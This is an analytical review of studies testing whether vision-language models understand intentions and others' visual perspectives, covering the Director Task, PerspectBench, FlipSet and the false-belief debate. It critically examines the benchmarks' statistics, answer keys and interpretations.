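Models could also fail for less interesting reasons, such as not recognising the blocks or not understanding "largest". Zhang and colleagues checked this with two floor controls, which are easier versions of a task that anyone who understands the instructions should pass. In one, they removed the partition. In the other, they moved the director to the model's side of the table, so that the partition no longer hid anything from him. In both, the right block was simply the largest or smallest one the model could see. All seven models that took these controls got at least 11 of 12 right. (The other two, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were too slow to include.)

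The controls are good evidence that the seven models understood the instructions and could see the blocks. Memory load doesn't seem to be the problem either. With a fourth block on the table, Gemini 3.0 Pro was still always right, Grok 4.3 got three right, and the other five were always wrong.

The controls also cast some doubt on the good scores for identifying what the director can see. When the director sat on the model's side, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly listed the blocks he could see in only seven scenes, compared with all 12 when there was no partition. It may have assumed that a partition always hides something. In the main test, a model can use this assumption to get the right answer without working out the director's line of sight.

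The two-step question helped some models a lot. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from zero to 12 and GPT-5.5 from zero to ten. These models could evidently take the director's view into account but didn't when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 barely improved, although it correctly stated what the director could see in eight of the 12 two-step scenes. GPT-5.4 stayed at zero, perhaps because it got the director's view right in only three scenes in this version, down from ten.

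### Why a score isn't a diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues compare the models with published averages for several groups of people. On the theory-of-mind clips, all nine models scored closer to a group of autistic adults, who averaged 2.9 for intention and 0.5 for fit, than to typical adults. The researchers warn against treating this as a diagnosis of any model. They use the human averages only as reference points and don't assign models a developmental age.

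The arithmetic supports this warning. A blank page, scoring zero for both intention and fit, would also be closer to the autistic adults' average (2.9 points away) than to the typical adults' (4.6 points away). Any very low score would be closer to the autistic group, whatever caused it. The models' averages also don't closely resemble the autistic adults', since the models attributed less intention but told stories that fitted better.

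The comparison on the Director Task is even stranger, because it uses the gap between accuracy on what the director sees and accuracy on which block to move. This gap is about 0.44 for typical adults and 0.34 for autistic adults. Kimi K2.6's gap of 0.42 is close to that of typical adults, but only because it did badly on the first question and got everything wrong on the second. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, so its gap is zero, which is closer to the autistic adults' average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's placement is an artefact.

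The paper's main conclusion is that eight of the nine models resemble one group of adults on one test and a different group on the other, but the raw scores are much more informative than these comparisons. A poor result on the triangles puts a model nearer to the autistic adults, while a poor result on acting for the director usually puts it nearer to the typical adults, so a model that did badly on both would seem to have a split profile.

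### People made of dots

Psychologists also use point-light displays, which remove objects and settings but keep real human movement. These displays show only dots at the main joints of a moving body, yet people easily recognise someone walking or dancing. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) introduced ActPLD, a benchmark with 158 displays of one person and 70 of people interacting.

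They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on what the person was doing and what they intended. The models chose one of three options and also described the display freely. For displays of one person, the models averaged from about 34% to 41%. The two people who provided the human baseline scored 93%. For interactions, the models averaged from about 29% to 50%.

The models' averages combine multiple-choice answers with free descriptions, for which 33%, the score expected from guessing among three options, isn't the right comparison. Averages slightly above 33% therefore don't show that the models did better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions about one person's intention, the six models scored between 31% and 46%. Guessing on 158 such questions would usually give a score within about seven points of 33%, and only GPT-4o and the Qwen model scored above that range.

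The free descriptions are harder to explain. On displays of one person, models described the right action or intention about 35% of the time. A model that truly recognised 35% of the displays and guessed on the rest should get about 56% of the multiple-choice questions right:

0.35 + 0.65 × ⅓ ≈ 0.56 or 0.57

The actual average was under 38%. One possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the descriptions generously. It had the right answer while marking, so it could give credit for details such as flapping arms for a chicken dance, even if the description never named the action.

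The models also saw very little of each movement. Kadambi and colleagues gave them eight consecutive frames, each only 128 pixels wide. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for video, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, which is hardly enough time to see someone sit down. It's unclear whether the two people in the baseline saw the same eight frames or the whole movement. If they saw more, the gap between their 93% and the models' scores exaggerates the difference in ability.

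ActPLD measures action recognition more than it measures understanding of intentions. Its actions include washing windows and climbing a ladder, and anyone who recognises window-washing from the dots knows roughly what the person intends. Models' scores for naming the action and for naming the intention were positively correlated across actions.

Some models can't judge what a point-light figure intends because they don't recognise the dots as a body. In an earlier test by the same group, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), a version of Gemini 2.0 mistook a still of a point-light figure for a constellation. Newer versions recognised the body, but turning the picture by 20 degrees disrupted every model in the comparison, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

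### Helping, hindering and crossing difficult ground

An earlier study, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025), tested five models using only still images from experiments on intuitive psychology, the everyday understanding of other people's minds. The strongest models were GPT-4V (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024).

One task shows an astronaut's route across different kinds of ground, past packages that the astronaut can pick up. If the astronaut takes a long detour around a patch of ground, it is probably hard to cross. If the astronaut crosses it anyway to fetch a package, the package is probably valuable. Inferring this from the route calls for inverse planning. The models' estimates of the ground's difficulty and the packages' value were only weakly related to people's.

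In the other task, a red figure on a grid has ten moves to reach a star, while a blue figure pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder it. Models rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether blue was trying to help. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues calculated a coefficient for how much each model's ratings rose as people's ratings rose. The highest model coefficient was 0.19, compared with 0.93 when individual people's ratings were compared with the group's average. Claude 3 Opus had a coefficient of −0.25, so it tended to give higher ratings to scenes that people rated lower.

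Poor visual perception could explain part of this. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus struggled to count the boxes in the second task, although no image had more than three. A model that can't locate the boxes can't tell whom they are blocking. The study also limited GPT-4V's output to a single token, enough for a number but not for reasoning. The results describe how these models answered at the time, but they are a poor guide to current models.

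### A version of Woodward's experiment that some models pass

Newer models did much better in a test from *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025), whose current version includes models from 2026. Treger and Ullman turned Woodward's reaching experiment into short animations. A character, such as a girl or a dog, moves to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. The viewer chooses which of two pictures shows what happens next: the character going to the same object in its new place, or going to the same place, where the other object now is.

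A second set of animations replaces the girl with an inanimate thing, such as a ball, which a pendulum pushes towards one of the objects. A ball has no goal, so it should roll to the same place as before. Treger and Ullman counted "same object" as correct for people and animals and "same place" as correct for inanimate things. They tested eight models on 100 animations of each kind. They also tested 200 adults, who each watched one animation.

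They report accuracy separately for each kind of animation, which can make a simple bias look like a lack of understanding. The two kinds work somewhat like a matched pair, so it's more useful to compare how often each model chose "same object" for a person or animal with how often it did for a thing. The table gives these rates, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Who answered | "Same object" for a person or animal | "Same object" for a thing | Difference |
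|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

Four of the eight models clearly treated people and animals differently from things. Claude Opus 4.6 did distinguish the two, choosing "same object" six times as often for people and animals as for things. Its accuracy for people and animals was only 37% because it had a strong tendency to expect any movement to be repeated.

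A model could succeed here without considering goals by relying on the visible push, since only one of the two kinds of animation has a pendulum. The animations are also easy to put into words. "The girl went to the cake, and the cake is now on the left" contains all the necessary information, whereas the coaxing triangles are hard to describe without interpreting them.

Famous experiments may also appear in a model's training data. Many textbooks and papers describe Woodward's study, so a model could have learned its result from them and applied it to the animations. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues argue that models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers to their tasks, because the images and the human ratings were in separate files. But a model can still learn the general logic of an experiment from any written account of it.

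Exposure in training is a much better explanation for the models' successes than for their failures. Researchers have described the triangle clips in print since 2000, including what each one is meant to show, and the models still scored about half as high as adults on intention.

### Do models fail to see the motion?

A model that can't follow a movement will also misjudge its purpose, and evidence from ordinary videos suggests that VLMs often can't follow movements. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) asked models whether three-second clips were playing forwards or backwards. The clips included falling objects and people cutting things up or putting them together. People were right 89% of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The human score was about 78% before the researchers excluded repetitive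 movements that people find hard to judge, but the gap is large either way.

More frames didn't help much. GPT-4.1 scored 57% with two frames a second and 61% with all 30. This makes it less likely that the triangle results would improve greatly if models saw 100 stills instead of 16. Many models also strongly tended to answer "forward", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of the clips. Reversing the stills may have made so little difference because the models didn't detect it.

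For some actions, the direction of time determines the intention. *ArrowGEV* (2026) describes a test in which a small Qwen model had to find when an event such as "opening a door" happens in a video. The model still reported the door opening when the video was reversed and showed it closing. Training may reduce such weaknesses. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) trained a model by rewarding it for interpreting a video differently when the video was reversed. Its accuracy on questions that depend on the order of events rose by up to about 20%.

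Motion can also be hard to interpret because of the physics. Ying and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro their animations, along with the rules and the list of possible goals. A program set each figure's goal, and the model can't lose points for a literal style, so two of the objections to the triangle study don't apply. Gemini still did badly, especially when two figures competed for an object. Across all the animations, its answers correlated with people's at less than 0.6, compared with 0.82 for the researchers' own simulation model. Two figures dragging an object in opposite directions can look much like two figures carrying it together, and Ying and colleagues suggest that poor physical common sense explains part of Gemini's failure.

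Problems with seeing bodies and movement could explain nearly all of the failures on ActPLD and an unknown share of those on the triangles. They can't explain the failures on the Director Task, because it has no motion and the models passed its floor controls. On that task, most models had the information they needed but didn't use it to work out which block the director meant.

Researchers could test the two explanations for the triangles by describing the movements in writing, without words like "coax" or "tease". The description might say that the large triangle leaves the box, returns, touches the small one and leaves again, while the small one moves to the opening and stops. If a model then explained that the large triangle was encouraging the small one to leave, its earlier failure would have been mainly visual. If it still reported only movements, better video processing would not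 be enough. GPT-4o needed help to infer what the person wanted in Gelpí and colleagues' restaurant problem, even though that problem was entirely in writing.

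## Does success on intentions and failure on viewpoints show two separate abilities?

Models generally do well at choosing what people in pictures intend, but on the Director Task, most chose a block that the director couldn't see. Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2024 when they gave 37 models both IntentBench and a companion test of viewpoints, PerspectBench. They suggest that models can work out intentions from general knowledge but lack the mental simulation needed to work out how a scene looks to someone else.

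### The doll and the cans

PerspectBench tests level-2 perspective-taking with an adaptation of Piaget's Three Mountain Task. In the original task, a child looks at a model of three mountains from every side. Another person then looks at the model from a different position than the child, and the child picks the photograph that shows what that person sees. Four-year-olds typically pick the photograph of their own view, while children of seven or eight can generally pick the right one.

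PerspectBench replaces the mountains with three or four ordinary cans, and a doll faces them from various angles. Of its 241 items, 209 use a single picture and 32 use several. None of the 37 models scored above chance, which is about 29%. GPT-4o, which came close to the human baseline on IntentBench, did worse on PerspectBench than most of the other models.

Larger models did no better than small ones. The line that Gao and colleagues fitted to the scores is

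accuracy = 0.1437 − 0.0057 × size

If size is again on a logarithmic scale, this gives 12% to 15% for the open models, about half the chance level. Size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores.

Gao and colleagues also compared each model's two scores using a paired t-test, which divides the average gap by its standard error:

t = average gap / (standard deviation of the gaps / √37)

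The result was 17.65, so the average gap was about 2.9 times the standard deviation of the gaps. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that consistent. The correlation between the two scores was 0.025, so a model's score on intentions is almost no help in predicting its score on viewpoints.

### From two scores to two kinds of thinking

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how people understand one another. According to simulation theory, we recreate the other person's situation in our own minds to judge what they see, think or want. According to the rival view, theory-theory, we apply general knowledge about how minds and behaviour are related. For example, we know that people running for a bus usually want to catch it, so we don't have to imagine being them to work out what they want.

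Gao and colleagues connect the two tests to these theories. They argue that working out how the cans look to the doll requires an internal model of the scene that the viewer can mentally rotate. The VLMs fail this test, so they either have no such model or can't use it. But the best of them interpret intentions nearly as well as people do, which suggests that understanding intentions may not require simulation.

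Part of this argument is about people, because Gao and colleagues present VLMs as a way to study how the two abilities are related in general. But showing that a machine can do something without simulation doesn't show that people do it that way, just as the way a calculator multiplies doesn't show how children multiply.

Whether children understand intentions before or after they learn level-2 perspective-taking depends heavily on the task. Gao and colleagues write that understanding intentions comes much later, which has made it hard to test in people whether one ability depends on the other. But in Meltzoff's study, 18-month-olds completed actions that an adult had tried and failed to do, years before children pass the Three Mountain Task. On these two tasks, children also succeed on intentions while failing on viewpoints.

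### What the statistics can show

The large t value shows that models score higher on IntentBench than on PerspectBench, but this would also happen if both tests measured the same ability and PerspectBench were much harder. Nearly every student does better on an easy spelling test than on a hard one, and we don't conclude from this that the two tests measure separate abilities.

The evidence for two separate abilities would be stronger if some models did well only on intentions and others only on viewpoints. All 37 models did better on intentions. In CoreCognition's table, only seven models seem to do better on viewpoints, and their scores are almost certainly misprinted.

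Scores on an easy and a hard test of the same ability should rise together, so the near-zero correlation would be better evidence of two abilities if a higher PerspectBench score meant better perspective-taking, but below the chance level it may not. A model that can't make out the picture and guesses will score about 29%. If another model sees the cans perfectly but always picks the photograph that matches its own view, it will score close to zero, although it has better vision and is no worse at taking the doll's perspective. This could explain why GPT-4o scored below most weaker models, and why the trend with size is flat or slightly negative.

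The correlation is also imprecise. If the 37 models were independent, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.35. But they aren't independent, since eight belong to the LLaVA family and six to InternVL, and judging by their names there are only about 15 families. Counting each family as one case would widen the range to roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The gap between the two tests would still be very clear, with a t value of about 11 if the gaps varied as much between families as between models.

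### Asking about viewpoints and intentions in the same picture

IntentBench's realistic photographs also look very different from PerspectBench's images of a doll and cans. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen many more pictures like those in IntentBench than like those in PerspectBench during training.

*Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* (2025) addresses this problem with the Omni-Perspective benchmark, which asks questions at five levels about one real-world image. Its more than 2,200 questions cover three concepts from theory of mind. Across 61 models, performance followed the order the researchers expected from human development, except that level-2 perspective-taking did not fit that order.

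The weakness on viewpoints therefore isn't just a result of using cans and dolls. But the comparison can't ensure that the questions are equally difficult. Several of the researchers also worked on PerspectBench, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

*Beyond Recognition* also holds the picture constant, asking seven questions about each of 144 scenes that contain one toy figure and one object. GPT-4o counted everything correctly and scored 87.5% on whether the figure could see the object (level 1). None of the other eight models scored above 59% on that question, where guessing gives 50%. When asked where the object was from the figure's point of view, GPT-4o scored 59.0% and the other models scored 20% to 40%.

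The last question is meant to test level 2, but every accepted answer in the key includes "front" or "back". A model could get full marks by answering "front" when the figure can see the object and "back" when it can't, without working out the figure's left and right. GPT-4o's score is low partly because models often said that objects behind the figure were to its left or right. Avoiding this error requires only the front/back rule, which is simpler than mental rotation.

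Telling models which way the figure was facing only slightly improved their answers about whether it could see the object, so not noticing the direction explains little of their mistakes. Some mistakes had nothing to do with geometry. Claude 3 Sonnet often failed because it rejected the question's premise, for example by pointing out that a toy has no vision. The prompt told it to assume that the figure could see, but a doll is still an odd choice for testing whether models understand people.

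### Copying the camera's view

Gao and colleagues argue that the models can see the pictures but are egocentric, because a model that couldn't see them should score at about chance. This is a good reply to the objection that the models can't make out the cans. If the camera's view is always among the options and always wrong, a model that picks it half the time and guesses the rest of the time will score about 14.5%, which is close to the fitted line.

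In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by giving each kind of mistake its own answer option. Their benchmark, FlipSet, shows a card with letters or numbers on it and a plush monkey on the far side. If the card reads "81", the answer marked correct is "18", the egocentric answer is "81", and the other two options are "78" and "87".

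The researchers tested 103 publicly available models with 1 to 90 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the egocentric answer 75.9% of the time and the correct one 9.0% of the time. The best model scored 33.9%, but FlipSet has only 28 different items, so even that score isn't clearly above the 25% expected from guessing.

FlipSet's answer key does not match its scenes. The key rotates each string by 180 degrees, which is how a card lying flat on a table looks to someone sitting opposite. But in FlipSet the card stands upright and the monkey sits behind it. If the card is opaque, the monkey can't see the writing at all, and if it is transparent, the monkey sees a mirror image. Rotating "81" gives nearly the same result as mirroring it, but for the letter "q" the key is "b", while the mirror image is "p". One model answered "p", with the explanation that the monkey was looking from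 the opposite side, and Wang and colleagues counted this as an error. The scores for correct answers are therefore unreliable, although copying "q" from the camera's view would be wrong either way.

Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's | 90.4% |
| Rotate the string, with no reference to the monkey's view | 26.1% |
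| Say what the monkey sees | 10.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have the two component abilities but can't combine them. They multiply each model's scores on the first two tasks to predict its score on the third, and 22 of the 24 models did worse than predicted. But the average score on rotation was 26.1%, about what guessing gives, so most of these models may not have had both abilities in the first place. A model that can't rotate a string might guess when asked to rotate one, and copy the camera's view when asked what the monkey sees. It would then score about 25% on rotation and closer to zero on the monkey's view, even without any special difficulty in combining abilities.

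A few models fit the researchers' account better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on recognising that the views differ and 50.5% on rotation, but only 33.9% on what the monkey sees. Across the 24 models, scores on the full task had a correlation of 0.75 with rotation scores and almost no correlation with scores on recognising that views differ. Most models were near the maximum on recognising different views, so those scores varied too little to predict much. Still, the results suggest that much of the failure is geometric, since someone who can't imagine an object upside down will fail this test however well they understand other minds.

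### A rule that works from the opposite side

If models used mental simulation, they should be able to take a viewpoint from any angle. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, using pictures, seen from above, of a person in a room looking at symbols on the floor. They varied the angle between the person's orientation and the viewer's. At 0° the two share a viewpoint, and at 180° they face each other, so a 6 for one is a 9 for the other. The table shows accuracy for three of OpenAI's models.

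| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: which symbol does the person see? | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| o4-mini: which symbol does the person see? | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3: which symbol does the person see on a given side? | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

GPT-4o mini seems to have answered from the camera's viewpoint, which usually gives the right answer at small angles and nearly always gives the wrong one at large angles. This pattern is clearer evidence of egocentrism than a single score below chance, because answering from the camera's viewpoint explains both the model's successes and its failures.

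The reasoning model o4-mini showed a different pattern, doing best when the person faced the viewer and worst at intermediate angles. Prunty and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use a simple rule, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9, which works only when the viewpoints are opposite. People stay accurate at all angles but take longer to answer as the angle increases. When a question combined the symbol's appearance with its position, as in o3's row, even opposite viewpoints were difficult.

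These results also weaken the link between level-2 tasks and simulation. If a model can pass from the opposite side by simply swapping left and right, a good score there doesn't show that it simulates anything. A program could also use coordinates to calculate views from other angles. People may need mental rotation for these tasks, but that wouldn't mean the tasks themselves require it.

Prunty and colleagues also ran a Director Task with objects in a four-by-four grid. Sometimes the director's left and right were reversed relative to the model's, and sometimes an object that fitted his description was hidden from him. For o3, reversing left and right lowered accuracy only from 85% to 77%, but hidden objects lowered it from 97% to 37%. The division into two levels implies the opposite pattern, since knowing what someone can see is supposed to be easier than knowing how it looks to them.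 The results were similar with a text diagram in place of the picture, so poor vision can't be the main reason for the errors.

### When asking about the viewpoint changes the choice

An egocentric answer may also come from how a model interprets the question. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on a Director Task with numbered blocks. In their 160 main scenes, the largest block is always hidden from the director, who says "move the largest block", again meaning the largest he can see. They used two versions of the prompt, which were identical except that one first required the model to list the blocks visible to the director.

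| Model | Right block, without the question about visibility | Right block, with the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.3% | 87.9% |

With the question, GPT-5.6 Terra went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. It chose the hidden block in 92% of its replies, although it usually listed the visible blocks correctly. Five of the GPT models also got a version that asked how many blocks were on the table instead. That question affected them much less, so for these models the extra work of answering a question first isn't the main cause.

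Guo and colleagues think that after answering the visibility question for the director, the model takes "the largest block" in the request about its own move to mean the largest one it can see itself. In support of this, six GPT models chose the hidden block much less often when asked which number the director wanted them to move. The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, also supports it. In 318 of the 334 cases where the model chose the hidden block after the visibility question, its reasoning indicated that the director couldn't see that block. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose, but here it fits the effect of changing the wording.

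The problem nearly disappeared when one added sentence stated that the director doesn't know about blocks he can't see and that his words refer only to blocks he can see. The six GPT models then chose the hidden block in at most 7.9% of replies. They still made other mistakes, mostly choosing the visible block with the largest number painted on it.

This makes it harder to interpret the Director Task scores from Zhang and colleagues. In their study, GPT-5.5 chose the right block in none of 12 scenes, and asking about visibility first helped most models instead of hurting them. The two studies used different scenes, labels and wording, and Guo and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the effect. But a model that scores zero in one version of the task and 93% in another doesn't simply lack the ability to use someone else's viewpoint.

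Ambiguous wording can't explain every failure. Prunty and colleagues told their models that the person was asking for an item he could see, and o3 still did badly with hidden objects. Guo and colleagues' study tests only what the director can see, not how the blocks look to him, so it doesn't show that models can do PerspectBench's task.

### How much of the dissociation survives?

Models from 2024 and 2025 do score higher on intentions than on viewpoints. Omni-Perspective found that viewpoints were unusually difficult even when the pictures were the same, and CoreCognition found that perspective-taking scores fell slightly as models grew. There is much weaker evidence that models use general knowledge to judge intentions but lack the simulation needed to judge viewpoints. Poor mental rotation, a tendency to answer from the camera's position and misread questions could together produce the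 same scores.

These weaknesses would seldom matter on IntentBench. A model doesn't have to rotate the scene to work out why a woman is riding through a ticket barrier on a man's shoulders. But some intentions depend on what a person can see. Suppose a man is walking towards a wet floor, and a warning sign has writing on only one side. He may be ignoring the warning if the writing faces him, but he may not know about it if the writing faces the camera. Testing models on matched photographs like these would show whether they can use a viewpoint to work out an intention, which separate scores on IntentBench and PerspectBench can't show.

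The statement that no model passes is now too broad. On CoreCognition's perspective-taking questions, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 43% and o1 55%, both probably above chance but far below the human score of 92%. On the simpler task of judging what someone else can see, some recent models make almost no egocentric errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right block in all 12 of Zhang and colleagues' scenes, and GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only two of 800 replies, even when asked the question that misled the other GPT models.

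The best evidence still suggests that models fail at level-2 perspective-taking from arbitrary angles, but it comes from older models. The strongest model Prunty and colleagues tested was o3, from 2025, and FlipSet covers only models with up to 90 billion parameters. Whether the leading models of late 2026 can work out how a scene looks from the side is still unknown.

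## What does a pass show about understanding?

When a model chooses "cool the hot noodles faster" for the woman with a fan on her chopsticks, its answer matches the answer key. Saying that the model understands what she is doing could mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It picks the agreed answer | It scores well above chance on questions that people answer alike |
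| It uses the picture | It scores higher with the picture than without it |
| Its answer depends on the relevant fact | It gets both versions of a matched pair right |
| Its ability carries over | It succeeds on tasks that look different but need the same inference |
| It acts on what it infers | Its actions suit the other person's goal, and change when the goal changes |
| It represents the goal internally | Researchers can detect the goal in the model's internal activity, and altering that activity alters what the model says and does |

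The claims are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to establish. IntentBench's published results support only the claim that models pick the agreed answer, because Gao and colleagues report neither a blind baseline nor matched pairs.

IntentBench also covers a small part of what psychologists mean by understanding intentions. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists five kinds of task: completing an action that someone tried and failed to do, recognising that the same action can have different intentions behind it, predicting actions from intentions, attributing intentions to ambiguous figures, and explaining social events. IntentBench mostly tests the last. A model that explains odd photographs well might still do badly on the others, as the results with moving triangles suggest.

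### The same answers or the same reasoning?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind to two meanings of "having" it. In the first, a model must draw the same conclusions as people from the same behaviour. In the second, it must also reach them by the same kind of computation. Some researchers specify that computation as inference from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it, using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, as in inverse planning.

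A program that looks up 7 × 3 in a stored table gives the same answer as a pupil who works it out, but it fails when the numbers aren't in the table. An engineer could keep raising the program's score by adding every failed question to the table, but the program still wouldn't have learned to multiply. Hu and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "training away". Gao and colleagues published four of GPT-4o's failures with the correct answers, so a later model's success on those four items would be weak evidence of understanding.

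Their other example is the mirror test. A child with a red dot on her forehead looks in a mirror, and if she touches her own forehead, psychologists conclude that she recognises herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation people use, but psychologists still disagree about what that is, so nobody can say exactly what a model would have to match. In practice, researchers mostly look for evidence of it in how models behave on new cases. Hu and colleagues recommend a benchmark called AGENT, in which a model might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes then show a character going through a hole in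 a barrier. A model should pass if it has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort, but not if it has learned only about bridges.

### Credit the model or doubt the test?

A similar argument began with written stories about false beliefs. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested models on 40 of them. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. It solved 90% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

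Kosinski suggested that the models had either developed theory of mind as a by-product of learning language or solved the tasks using unknown patterns in language. If they used such patterns, people might be able to do the same, and psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research that relied on these tasks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) summarized Kosinski's dilemma as a choice between accepting the tests and crediting the models with theory of mind, or denying that the models have it and doubting the tests.

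Ullman first responded that GPT-3.5 hadn't really passed. When he made the bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it contained chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that GPT-3.5 might not have understood transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found some support for the second point in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In their tests, models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. But to make this inference, a model needs to know that popcorn is visible through clear plastic, which is a physical fact, and that Sam will know about the popcorn because she can see it, which psychologists usually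 count as part of theory of mind. Transparency also can't explain the error about the label that Sam wrote herself.

Kosinski later added stories in which the character's belief is true. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks but GPT-3.5 solved only 20%, so Ullman was largely right about GPT-3.5.

He had expected models to improve, so he also argued that the dilemma would fail even if they passed every variation. We don't judge minds by answers alone. A recorded voice that wishes us a nice day isn't being friendly, although a person using the same words might be. Children encounter far less language than models do, and we have other reasons to think their minds work like ours. A test that gives good evidence about a child can therefore give poor evidence about a model.

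Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Ullman argues that a test can have construct validity for one group of test-takers but not for another. The argument applies to people too, since a vocabulary test stops measuring vocabulary if the pupil has a dictionary. However, a sceptic could use the same argument to dismiss any result. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds.

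The dilemma is also much weaker for IntentBench than for false-belief tasks. Psychologists have used false-belief tasks with children for decades, so doubting the tasks would call that research into question. Gao and colleagues built IntentBench to test models, and no body of research on people depends on it. Someone who thinks that models pass it without understanding intentions can therefore blame the test without doubting findings about people.

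### Why a good explanation is weak evidence

GPT-3.5 also said, without being asked, that Sam should have looked inside the bag before trusting the label. Kosinski took this as a sign that the model understood where her false belief came from. But in Ullman's variation, Sam had just written the false label herself and so had no reason to be misled by it, yet the same model predicted that she would trust it.

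GPT-4o explained its IntentBench answers after giving them, so each answer was part of the text it was continuing. After answering "cleaning the tank", it would naturally mention cleaning tools, whatever had led it to choose that option. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on GPT-4 which found that models can give compelling explanations that have very little to do with how they reached an answer. Research on confabulation shows that people do this too.

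Researchers could check this by telling the model that it had chosen "catching a fish" and asking why. If it defended that answer as fluently as the one it actually chose, its explanations would mainly show that it is good at justifying answers.

Explanations are still useful because they give researchers predictions to test. If a model's explanation is that it relied on the cleaning tools, researchers can edit the tools out of the picture and see whether the answer changes. Reasoning that a model generates before its answer is somewhat better evidence, because it can affect the answer, but it needs the same kind of check.

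### People use context and habit too

A model that chooses "to repair the roof" because people on ladders usually repair things may not have considered this person's mind. But people who choose that answer may not have done so either. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, argue that people rely on scripts, or familiar sequences of events, for much of social life. In their example, a colleague in a hot office asks you to open the window, and you get up without wondering why they asked you. You start to wonder only when you notice that the colleague is sitting closer to the window than you are.

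On this view, it is unfair to call a model's knowledge of what people usually do with ladders a shortcut, because most of the students who took IntentBench probably relied on the same knowledge. Inverse planning also uses it, since the calculation includes how likely each goal was before anyone moved. A model that ignored this knowledge would be worse at understanding people.

The office example also contains the best reply. People who follow a script notice when something doesn't fit, and then think harder. Suppose a photograph shows a customer in a hardware shop bouncing on the bottom step of a ladder while a salesman watches. Most people would choose "to test the quality of the ladder". A model that still answered "to repair the roof" would be relying on habit where most people wouldn't. Using context is therefore compatible with understanding, but a model must also be able to override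 the expectations that context creates, and a single ordinary scene can't show whether it can.

The source of the context also matters. A robot could use a ladder against a roof as a clue in real life, but the list of options in the noodle item exists only in the test. A person who worked out the answer from that list would also be taking a shortcut.

Knowing what people usually do with ladders and noodles is part of the skill if IntentBench is supposed to measure how well models recognise people's ordinary purposes. But if the benchmark is supposed to test whether models attribute mental states, both people and models can use this knowledge to pass without attributing any. The human baseline would then not show how people score when they use theory of mind.

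### When a failure hides an ability

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4o's answer about the ladder in the stairwell is probably an example, since its explanation matched the interpretation in the answer key.

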